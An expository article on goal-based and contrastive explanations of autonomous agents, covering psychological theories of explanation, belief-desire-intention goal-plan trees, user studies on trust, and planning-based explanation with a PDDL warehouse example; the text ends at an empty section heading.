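# Explaining autonomous agents by their goals: the environment models this requires and where it fails

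## What is a goal-based explanation, and what does it require?

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to reach some result. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots and many computer-controlled characters in games. A goal-based explanation answers the question "why did you do that?" by naming the goal of the agent's action and showing how the action served it. An example is "I stopped so that the pedestrian could cross." Researchers also call such explanations "teleological", from the Greek for an end or purpose.

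The explainer is whatever produces the answer. It may be part of the agent or a separate program that examines the agent from outside. The listener is the person who asks.

These explanations belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies how AI systems can explain their outputs to people. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into data-driven work, which studies how the input data contributed to a decision, and goal-driven work, which tries to justify an agent's behaviour to a lay user. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) had already described what goal-driven work should aim for. Its main example is a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out with little help, and is then debriefed by a supervisor who asks about particular choices.

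### A robot takes the ramp

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicine from the pharmacy to a ward one floor up. The ramp takes 7 minutes and the lift takes 4, but the robot's latest information shows a 5-minute queue at the lift, which brings that route to 9 minutes. The robot takes the ramp. A nurse who usually sees it come out of the lift asks why, and it answers, "I was taking the medicine to the ward, and the lift would have taken 2 minutes longer."

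To work out those 2 minutes, the robot needs an environment model, which describes the possible states of the world, what each action requires and changes, and how long each action takes. A state is everything the model records about the world at one moment, here the robot's position, whether it has the medicine on board, and the length of the queue. Riding the lift has a precondition (the robot must be at the lift doors), an effect (the robot is now upstairs) and a duration in minutes. When researchers write that a robot "believes" there is a queue, they may mean only that its model records one.

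The nurse is asking a contrastive question, "why this rather than that?", in which the lift is the foil, the alternative that did not happen. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an answer to such a question should cite a cause of what happened, together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of what did not happen. The explainer can then leave out everything the two cases share. The robot's charged battery and its order from the pharmacy both helped cause its trip up the ramp, but it would have needed both for the lift as well, so the explainer can omit them and cite the wait, which differs between the routes.

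The right answer depends on the foil. Miller retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". That explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Similarly, the lift's travel time would not have answered the nurse's question if she had meant "why did you come now, rather than after visiting hours?" She might also have compared two real days by asking "why did you take the ramp today, when you took the lift yesterday?" Miller treats this as a separate kind of question, because both events happened and the explainer has to find what changed between them.

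People often leave the foil unsaid. The central finding of Miller's earlier survey of more than 250 papers, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), was that explanations are contrastive. Yet in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), a study of the explanations people expect robots to give, only two answers explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This is compatible with Miller's view, since a foil can be implicit, but the explainer then has to guess it, which can be hard. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a self-driving car that brakes to a halt when another vehicle cuts into its path. The car could have slowed smoothly, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield, and a passenger who asks "why did it stop?" could have either alternative in mind.

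### Purposes and influential inputs

Most explanation methods for systems that learn from labelled examples instead highlight the input features, weights or pixels that mattered to a decision, as Montese notes. One popular tool, SHAP, gives each input a share of the credit for the output. For the hospital robot, such a tool might report that the queue reading influenced the choice of route most, and the time of day noticeably less.

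An engineer looking for a faulty sensor may want just this list of influences. A nurse learns from it that the queue affected what the robot did, but not what the robot was trying to achieve. The robot might have been saving time, avoiding crowds, or obeying a rule that gives patients priority at the lift. Each possibility fits the list but leads to a different prediction about what the robot will do tomorrow.

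A list of influences can also fail to answer the question being asked. Miller imagines a program that labels a picture "crow". Asked why, it could highlight the beak, feathers, wings and feet, which are all crow features. But magpies have them too, so they don't help someone who already knows the picture shows a bird and asks "why a crow instead of a magpie?" That person needs the features that distinguish the two birds.

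### Why people ask for purposes

Much of this research draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of everyday explanation. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, illustrate it with two explanations: that Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, and that she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Her wish is her reason for studying, since she chose to study in light of it, but it is only a cause of her nervousness, which she did not choose. People look for reasons when they take a behaviour to be intentional, and for causes when they do not.

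On this account, a reason explanation assumes subjectivity and rationality. Subjectivity means that the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room" stops making sense if the speaker adds that Anne had no idea he had helped. Rationality means that the agent wanted an outcome, believed that an action would lead to it, and so formed the intention to act. Goals and beliefs have different roles in this reasoning. Malle (2005) writes in *Folk Theory of Mind* that desires represent the end and beliefs represent aspects of the path towards it.

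An intentional action can be explained by the agent's reasons, but *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* also describes two other kinds of explanation in its summary of Malle's scheme. One cites the history behind the agent's reasons, as when someone attributes Kim's failure to vote to laziness. (Kim did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote".) The other cites enabling factors, which explain why the action succeeded, not why the agent intended it. All three kinds apply to the hospital robot. Its reason for taking the ramp was that the lift would have been slower. The history behind that reason is that its designers cared about delivery times, and its strong motors enabled it to climb. If the robot bumped into a trolley on the way because a wheel slipped, the collision would be unintentional, and the explanation would cite the slip as a plain cause rather than a goal.

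Malle developed the theory to describe how people explain human behavior. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf review evidence that people also explain robots by beliefs and desires. The expected explanations in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* fit this pattern. Most of the human-like explanations cited what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and very few cited feelings.

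The most detailed test comes from Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made short animations of 14 traffic scenarios, seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls onto the road, and a child then runs out from behind a truck. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven scenarios, learned where the blue car was going, and wrote four texts about each scenario. They described the car's actions, explained why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (the purpose prompt), explained how the scene had influenced it (the mechanism prompt), and said what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (the counterfactual prompt). Half of the writers read that it was a self-driving car, and the other half only that it was a car.

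In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations from the last three prompts. Each explanation received five to seven sets of ratings, on five-point scales, for whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The researchers averaged these ratings into one quality score. Raters also judged how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions.

Explanations from the purpose and mechanism prompts both scored slightly higher than the counterfactual ones, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, so purpose had no advantage over mechanism in this comparison. But whatever the prompt, explanations scored higher when raters judged them to be about the car's goals. This judgement predicted quality better than mentions of the road layout or of other drivers did, and it was also the best predictor of trust. Purposive wording such as "waited to" or "in order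 to" also appeared in 138 of the 361 plain descriptions (38%), even though nobody had asked for it.

Writers who thought they were explaining a self-driving car produced explanations that scored no differently from those of writers who had read only "car". This shows that the label did not lead writers to give worse or less purposeful explanations. It is weaker evidence that people treat machine and human drivers alike, because the rating questions referred to a self-driving car throughout.

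In an older experiment by Celar and Byrne, which Gyevnar and colleagues cite, people instead preferred counterfactual explanations of a program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may see a self-driving car as an agent but not a program that applies a simple rule. In the self-driving car study, the counterfactual prompt was about changes to the scene ("if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped"), whereas the purpose prompt was about changes to the action, as in the nurse's question about the lift. The low scores of the counterfactual answers are therefore not evidence against answering with a foil.

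Gyevnar and colleagues attribute the appeal of purposes to their robustness. Someone who intends to drive home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed. Likewise, a listener who knows that the hospital robot is trying to get medicine to the ward can expect it to look for another way up when the ramp is shut. But the study measured how good explanations seemed to American participants in a domain they knew well. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether purposes helped anyone predict what the car would do.

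### Six things the explainer needs

The robot's one-sentence answer to the nurse requires six things: stated goals, a vocabulary for states, a model of actions with their costs, a record of what the agent believed at the time, the agent's rule for choosing, and some idea of what the listener believes. Langley and colleagues include most of these, in some form, in their account of what an explaining agent must represent and remember. Removing them one at a time shows what each contributes.

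Without a stated goal, the explainer can report that the robot went up the ramp and that the medicine reached the ward, but not that the robot went up the ramp to deliver the medicine. The robot may have been going to a charging point and just happened to have the medicine on board. Designers can supply the goal directly, for instance in a goal-plan tree, which is a diagram of an agent's goals, the ways of reaching each goal, and the actions involved in each way.

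The robot's answers can mention only what its vocabulary covers. Its sensors return distances and pixels, which it has to turn into terms such as "ramp", "lift" and "queue". Langley and colleagues want terms that people understand. This restricts the choice of vocabulary, since a robot can navigate well by numbered points on a map that would mean nothing to a nurse.

The action model has to cover the lift, even though the robot did not take it, because the 9 minutes for that journey are calculated from the model. Even a complete log of the robot's movements would not be enough to answer the question, because it would not include the lift journey. Some researchers use a simulator instead of a hand-written model. Others count how often actions lead from one state to another in observed behaviour and build a policy graph from the counts. Both approaches still need a way to compare what the agent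 did with the foil.

The queue may have gone by the time the nurse asks, so the explainer needs the state the robot recorded when it chose, rather than the current state. Langley and colleagues call for an episodic memory that stores the states, actions and values an agent considered, along with its reasons for preferring some options to others. Sado and colleagues describe a simpler version for agents that run on explicit beliefs and goals, in which the explainer selects from a log of the agent's past mental states and actions. Agents that only react to sensor input, with no model of the world, leave no such log of reasons.

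The robot's rule for choosing is easy to overlook because it isn't stated in the answer. Both routes lead to the ward, so the goal alone doesn't explain why the robot chose the ramp. The 2-minute difference matters only because the robot picks the fastest route. If it instead took the first route on its list that needs less than 10 minutes, and the ramp came first, every number in its answer would still be correct, but the difference would have played no part in the decision.

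Finally, a good explanation depends on what the listener knows. If the nurse already knows about the queue, "the lift would have taken longer" is enough. If she has just walked past the lift and seen nobody there, the same words will puzzle her, and the robot should mention its queue reading. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls for a model of the listener alongside the model of the agent, so that a robot can handle disagreements with the listener about the state of the world. Listeners can also be wrong about the robot itself. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person tried to trick a robot by moving a ball while the robot looked away. Of these, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that the person was deceiving it, although such robots arguably have no beliefs about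 other minds.

### False answers and unfaithful answers

A goal-based explanation can go wrong in two ways that look alike to the nurse. Suppose first that there was no queue for the lift that day, but the robot's model included a 5-minute one because a sensor had failed or the reading was ten minutes old. The robot still chose the ramp, and it tells the nurse that the lift would have taken 2 minutes longer. This is false, since the lift would have been 3 minutes faster, but the explanation is faithful because it reports the considerations that produced the decision.

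Suppose next that a separate program explains the robot's choice, and its model has no term for queues. It compares 7 minutes for the ramp with 4 for the best route and calculates that the ramp is 3 minutes slower. The program cannot give the robot's reason because that reason is not in the program's model.

| Source of the figures | Ramp | Lift | Lift minus ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's record when it chose | 7 min | 4 + 5 = 9 min | +2 min |
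| The hospital, on a day without a queue | 7 min | 4 min | −3 min |
| A separate explainer with no term for queues | 7 min | 4 min | −3 min |

The last two rows contain the same numbers. On a day without a queue, the separate explainer has correct information about both routes but still cannot explain why the robot took the ramp. A more accurate model of the world does not by itself make an explanation more faithful, because the explainer needs the agent's own model, including its mistakes.

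An agent's belief can explain its action even when the belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses a man who orders a gin and tonic, receives a glass of petrol, and takes it for his drink. Philosophers dispute whether he has a good reason to drink it, but his belief that it is gin explains why he does. Malle and colleagues contrast "she turned on the sprinkler because the plants were dry" with "because she thought the plants were dry". The second version doesn't commit the speaker to any claim about whether the plants were dry. Similarly, a robot can say "my last reading showed a 5-minute queue at the lift", which is both faithful and true even if nobody was waiting.

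Such rewording doesn't help the separate explainer. It might report that the robot made a mistake, or it might look for another goal that would make the ramp the better choice and tell the nurse that the robot was avoiding crowded places. That second explanation would be unfaithful because crowds had nothing to do with the choice, even if the ramp is less crowded and the nurse finds the answer satisfying.

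Malle and colleagues found something similar in people. In the first of their studies, students recalled how they had explained their own behaviour and someone else's. They gave an average of 0.90 reasons that cited beliefs for their own actions, but only 0.32 for other people's. They gave fewer reasons that cited desires for their own actions (0.56) than for other people's (0.74). Malle and colleagues think that observers can often infer a goal from general knowledge, while beliefs tend to depend on what a particular person happened to notice. Similarly, an outside program can easily guess that a hospital robot's goal is to deliver medicine, but it can't easily guess a queue reading from a few minutes ago.

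Listeners' ratings will not reliably expose an unfaithful answer, since a wrong reason can be as satisfying as the right one. An engineer can instead test for unfaithfulness by restoring the robot's record from that moment, deleting the queue and running the decision again. If the robot now takes the lift, the queue was part of its reason. Whether the answer was false is a separate question, which someone can check against the camera footage from the lift.

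## How does an agent with written goals say why it acted?

An agent's actions are easiest to explain when a programmer has written its goals, and the conditions for pursuing them, into its program. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents work this way. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues. The philosopher Michael Bratman used these terms to describe people as planners. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff then gave them a formal logic, and programmers can now use them to build agents in several programming languages.

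In one of these languages, AgentSpeak, a plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner has asked for a beer. The request gives the robot a goal that triggers five plans. One applies if the robot is at the fridge and believes there is beer inside, and has it open the fridge and take one. Another applies if the robot is at the fridge and believes there is no beer inside, and has it order more. The robot finds the plans that match its goal, discards those whose conditions it believes to be false, and commits to one of the rest, which becomes its intention. The program therefore already lists the robot's alternatives and the conditions for each.

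Around 2010, Maaike Harbers and colleagues used this structure to explain agents in virtual training. As Sado and colleagues describe it, the explainer could tell a trainee that a boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Trainees could see where they had misjudged what someone else knew or wanted.

Harbers's method relied on fixed patterns, such as giving the goal and the belief that made the action possible. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2021), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, replaced the patterns with a general algorithm and added preferences, which Malle calls "valuings", as a third kind of reason. They asked 109 people to rank five explanations of how someone got coffee. Explanations that combined preferences with beliefs, or that compared the coffee concretely with the alternatives, ranked above Harbers's pattern. Winikoff and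 Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, again found that people favoured explanations that included preferences, and found evidence that explanations with only one factor are too short.

### The coffee tree

The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree in which each action also has a precondition and an effect. In the coffee example, an agent can get poor free coffee from a kitchen, decent free coffee from a machine in Ann's office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop:

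- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in this order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the kitchen machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in this order)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a coffee pod
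    - Get coffee from the office machine
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (in this order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee from the shop

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the algorithm to questions with a foil. In this version, the tree also labels how the agent chooses. One label means the agent chooses freely among the available options, and another means it goes down a list and takes the first option whose condition holds. A third marks options whose conditions can never hold together, so only one is ever available. When a goal requires all of its parts, the tree records whether their order matters.

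### Six factors, or two

Suppose the agent got its own card, went to the kitchen and made coffee. A colleague's card was available too, and the agent had money for the shop, but Ann was not in her office. Someone asks, "why did you get your own card?"

The algorithm starts with desires. It moves up the tree from the action and collects every goal except those where the agent had to choose between options. "Get coffee" is one such goal, and Winikoff leaves it out because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative.

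To find the beliefs that explain an action, the algorithm collects the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it, and the false conditions that ruled out other options. It then removes any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. For example, an agent must be at the shop to get coffee there, but the explanation doesn't need to mention this because going to the shop is already a step in the plan.

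Wherever the agent made a free choice and another option was available, the algorithm adds that the agent preferred the option it chose.

These rules produce six factors to explain why the agent got its own card. Only two remain if the person asks, "why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?" The table also shows the result when the foil is going to the shop.

| Factor | Why the algorithm collects it | Foil: colleague's card | Foil: going to the shop |
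|---|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | Dropped | Kept |
| I had my own card | Precondition of the action | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Condition for kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Ruled out office coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Both cards were available | Kept | Kept |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Both were available | Dropped | Kept |

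The filter depends on where the paths to the action and the foil separate. The paths to the two cards separate at "get a staff card", so the algorithm drops everything that led the agent to that point. It also ignores the preconditions of earlier actions. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, Winikoff argues that someone who asks about this action probably found nothing odd in the actions before it.

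Winikoff works through only the colleague's card as a foil. The paths to the agent's own card and to the shop separate at the top of the tree, and applying the published rules with the shop as the foil removes nothing. The answer still includes Ann's absence and the preference between cards, although neither helps explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. The later paper *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter filter that would drop both, because it keeps only beliefs and preferences about alternatives relevant to the foil.

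When the listener gives no foil, the algorithm answers "why X?" with the union of E(X/F) over all valid foils F, where E(X/F) is the set of factors that explain action X against foil F. A foil is valid if it and X could each have been the first step after some choice. For the agent's own card, the valid foils include going to the shop, so the combined answer has all six factors again.

Under this definition, going to the kitchen has no valid foil because it comes second in its branch, after getting a card. If someone first notices the agent on its way to the kitchen and asks "why?", the contrastive answer would be empty, and the explainer would have to give the full answer instead.

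The 2021 version can also explain why the agent preferred an option. The programmer labels each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and specifies which of these matters most. The explainer can then report that the agent went to the shop because the coffee there was the best and quality mattered most. It can also report failed attempts. If Ann leaves for a meeting before the agent arrives, the agent can explain that it went to the shop because it had tried to get office coffee and failed.

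### How much shorter are contrastive answers?

A filter can only shorten an answer, so Winikoff measured how much shorter the answers became. The test used 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes, with up to five levels and two to five branches per goal. Winikoff based these settings on an existing 22-node tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action, a program compared the length of the full answer with that of the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

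Once the full answers had more than about 10 factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full answers on two trees written for a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics. But the conditions in the random trees are placeholders with names such as "P17", so the test can't show whether the filter keeps the factors a listener needs.

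### What people made of the answers

Winikoff tested that with people recruited online. They read three scenarios for each of two systems, a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One randomly chosen group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. Software selected the factors in each explanation from a goal-plan tree, and a person put them into English.

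Winikoff discarded 30 of the 161 responses because the participants failed attention checks, and another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust disagreed with their answers to a longer set of questions. That left 104, or about 35 per group. The second exclusion is a weakness because it removed a fifth of the remaining participants based on their answers about trust, one of the main things the study measured.

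| Median trust (1–5) | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanations | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanations | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last row is uncertain because the paper gives the two medians in one order when comparing the two kinds of explanation with each other and in the opposite order when comparing them with no explanation. Whichever order is correct, people trusted both systems more after contrastive explanations than after full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, though a study with groups this small could easily miss a modest difference.

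Participants also said whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, those who read full explanations were less confident that it had than those who read no explanation. In two others, they were less confident than those who read contrastive explanations. People who read contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one scenario (p = 0.041). This finding is weak because, with six separate tests, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is about one in four even if there is no real effect.

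The two scenarios in which full explanations lowered confidence are the most informative. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation included the fact that the first side was ready, while the contrastive one was only "I did this because I have a spatula." Its foil was tossing the pancake, which also requires the first side to be ready, so the filter had removed that fact. In the other, the drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it did this instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. A reader would more likely wonder why the drone was leaving the rescuer, and only the full explanation included the low battery, which would have answered that.

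At the end of the survey, all participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side. In these two scenarios they preferred the full explanations, even though those had made readers less confident in the system. They preferred the contrastive explanations in two of the other scenarios and had no clear preference in the last two. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves, so that the explainer answers the question they are asking.

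Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust, but the explanations also differed in content. In two scenarios the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, yet the full explanations gave its task as guiding the rescuer. The contrastive explanations left that clause out. This mismatch may account for some of the drone's lower trust score. None of the explanations in the six scenarios included a preference, although people had valued preferences most in the earlier surveys.

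More trust is also not always better. Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, and none of the scenarios had an explanation that should have alerted people to a mistake. The study therefore can't show whether contrastive explanations help people trust a system only when they should.

### When should a robot explain, and how much?

An agent could also explain itself without waiting for a question. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a robot that does kitchen chores. In one example, the user asks it to put used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, because it can't do that while holding cups.

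For each scenario, participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The analysis used 120 responses from the 33 people. Responses from the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation:

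| What the explanation contained | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The surprising action | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The robot's current intentions, at length | 3.34 |
| The robot's current beliefs, at length | 3.88 |
| The key facts behind the action, plus an unnecessary step | 4.06 |
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |

Goals scored low here, whereas in the self-driving car study by Gyevnar and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to explanations they judged to be about goals. The results may differ because those explanations were whole texts about a scene, while here the goal stood alone and each scenario had already told participants what chore the robot was doing. "I am cleaning the kitchen" doesn't help someone who has just asked the robot to clean the kitchen. They need to know how opening the dishwasher serves that goal, which depends on facts they may have missed.

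Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms. The first keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each action. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. The second collects the conditions behind the robot's current intention and the larger intentions it belongs to, then looks ahead for the step that will change one of those conditions. For the trip to the dishwasher, it finds that the door is closed and that the robot is about to open it.

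Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason, a programming system for AgentSpeak agents, but did not test it on a physical robot. The list of expected actions is also a crude model of surprise. Once the robot has explained one trip from the table to the dishwasher, it will not explain the next one, even if it makes that trip for a different reason.

Another way to control length is to let the listener ask for more. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021), the agent and the person reveal their versions of events to each other step by step until they find a difference or establish that they agree. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) instead presents explanations at several levels of detail, because a developer looking for a bug and an ordinary user need different explanations.

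### What the tree takes for granted

All these methods can use only the options and conditions in the program. If the coffee tree has no branch for a vending machine, the algorithm can't explain why the agent didn't use one. An omitted condition is harder to notice. Suppose the agent avoids the shop after dark, but the tree lists only money as a condition. The algorithm will treat the shop as available and report that the agent preferred kitchen coffee.

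This error is possible because the algorithm infers preferences from choices instead of looking up a recorded reason. If both cards were available and the agent took its own, the algorithm gives the explanation "I preferred my own card." That explanation is unfaithful if the agent simply takes the first option in its program that works.

The tree can represent such an agent correctly only if the programmer labels the choice as an ordered list. The explanation will then include only the earlier options that were unavailable, and no preferences. This also applies to a hospital robot that takes the first acceptable route on its list.

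Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge a related limit in their own method, Ex-Plan, which can't always explain why a robot selected one plan over another when both were possible. Ex-Plan compares the plan the robot followed with one that would have produced the foil (the alternative the user asked about). It finds the conditions that only the foil plan required, then searches the log for when each stopped being true. For example, the beer robot ordered beer rather than taking one from the fridge because, when it got there, it stopped believing that any was inside. If both plans had been possible, the log would have to record why the robot selected one, for instance because it came first or had a higher priority.

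Davies and Esfandiari show that Winikoff's method would also give the missing beer as the reason, but it would not include when the robot stopped believing there was beer. Ex-Plan's answer includes that time, which makes it more useful to someone investigating an incident, because they can check the sensor reading from that moment. So far, Davies and Esfandiari have tested Ex-Plan on three small scripted programs, but have not tested its explanations on people.

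Repetition is also hard to represent in a tree. After the robot takes a beer from the fridge, its plan sets the same goal again so that another plan can carry the beer to the robot's owner. In a tree, this goal would contain itself and branch without end. A robot may also do the same thing many times for different reasons, and a tree without times doesn't distinguish those occasions.

*AgentSpeaX* addresses this by building explanations from what the agent did while running. Each goal, belief and preference in an explanation is labelled with the time at which it mattered, so a cleaning robot can explain why it picked up rubbish on a particular occasion. This requires the agent to log its beliefs, the plans available to it and the steps it took. The explainer leaves out any internal operation whose preconditions and effects are unknown, so a correct explanation can still omit something that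 mattered.

### When another component made part of the decision

Robots rarely run on written plans alone. Often a trained image classifier must label something in a camera image as a "pedestrian" or an "obstacle" before any plan can take it into account. The explainer can accurately report the resulting belief, but it can't explain how the classifier arrived at it, because the tree doesn't contain that information.

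Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose limiting learned components to narrow jobs such as image classification and letting a BDI agent make the main decisions. All information in the robot also goes to the explainer, which stores sensor readings alongside the beliefs they led to. In their example, a rover inspecting drums of radioactive waste is heading to waypoint B when its sensors appear to show an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the rover can answer that it detected an obstacle and show the picture, so the operator can check whether the obstacle was real.

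The same rover could also explain why it would refuse an instruction. Suppose an inspector asks, "why can't you go to waypoint X?" The explainer passes the instruction to the agent as a trial run, finds the condition that blocks it, and replies that the waypoint is too close to a drum. This would let inspectors test safety rules before the rover moves, but only if the agent can evaluate an instruction without carrying it out, which would probably require changes to existing agents. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system. They also note that any part that runs separately from the agent and the explainer will be hard to explain.

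*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) considers a case in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The car answers that another vehicle was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was available. After further questions, the investigator learns that the car had prioritised avoiding other vehicles because its image classifier had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human. The pedestrian was carrying packages that hid part of their body.

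The car's first answer was faithful, but it didn't reveal the failure that mattered most. Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and explainer. The explainer for the written plans would report goals and beliefs, while the one for the classifier might highlight parts of the image or run altered versions of it through the classifier. When one component relied on information from another, its answer would refer to that component, so that the investigator's next question could be directed there. The investigator would see only a single interface.

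This works best when one component clearly made the decision, but several may share it. In Winikoff's example, the sensing component detects an obstacle, decides against stopping because of the car behind, and checks a set of driving rules for whether to change lanes. The rules exclude a lane change and invoke a planner, which selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. Each component can explain its own step, but no single component can fully answer "why didn't you stop?"

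Contrastive questions, which ask why the car didn't do something else, are harder still. A recorder can show which components helped select the action the car took, but the explainer must also work out how the components could together have selected the alternative. Either the recorders must store the alternatives that each component considered, or the explainer must be able to run the components again. Winikoff lists this as an open problem.

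A learned component could also choose between the plans. Suppose a neural network picks which coffee the agent gets. The tree still gives the correct options and conditions, and the algorithm still reports that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. But this report only restates the network's choice. The reasons for the choice are inside the network, and people may not be able to find them.

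## How does a planning program answer "why not the other plan?"

A goal-plan tree lists the ways of reaching a goal before the agent starts. A planner instead searches a model of the environment for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so the alternative a listener asks about may not have been worked out yet. The explainer has to find that plan before it can explain why the planner didn't choose it.

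A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes the actions with a single function, δ(a, s) = (s′, c), which means that doing action a in state s leads to state s′ and costs c. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, and in the simplest case its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

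Even small problems have too many states to list, so modelers describe each kind of action once, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and the planner works out which states the actions lead to.

### Two robots and six shelves

This section's main example comes from *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021). Two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. The journeys between neighbouring shelves, in order from shelf 1, take 4, 8, 5, 1, 3 and 4 minutes. Jerry starts at shelf 3 and Tom at shelf 5. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Before a robot can unload a pallet, one of the robots must set up the shelf, and a robot can't do that while carrying a pallet.

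Here is the action of moving between shelves in PDDL, with shortened names and a comment after each semicolon:

```
(:durative-action move
  :parameters (?r - robot ?a ?b - shelf)       ; robot r goes from a to b
  :duration (= ?duration (travel_time ?a ?b))  ; time depends on the path
  :condition (and
    (at start (robot_at ?r ?a))                ; r must be at a
    (at start (free ?b))                       ; b must be empty
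    (over all (connected ?a ?b)))              ; a path must join a and b
  :effect (and
    (at start (not (robot_at ?r ?a)))          ; r has left a
    (at start (not (free ?b)))                 ; no other robot may head for b
    (at end (robot_at ?r ?b))                  ; r arrives at b
    (at end (free ?a))))                       ; only now does a become free
```

These conditions are called the action's preconditions. A separate file lists the robots, shelves and pallets, their starting positions and the goal. The planner then fills in the action's variables, for example with Tom, shelf 5 and shelf 6.

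Because the robots work at the same time, the cost of a plan here is its total duration rather than a sum. The planner's plan takes 20.0 minutes:

| Robot | Actions and the minute each one starts |
|---|---|
| Tom | Go to shelf 6 (0), set it up (3), go to shelf 1 (4), set it up (8), go to shelf 2 (9) |
| Jerry | Load pallet 1 (0), go to shelf 6 by way of shelves 4 and 5 (2), unload (11), load pallet 2 (12.5), go to shelf 1 (14.5), unload (18.5) |

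### One action makes a later one possible

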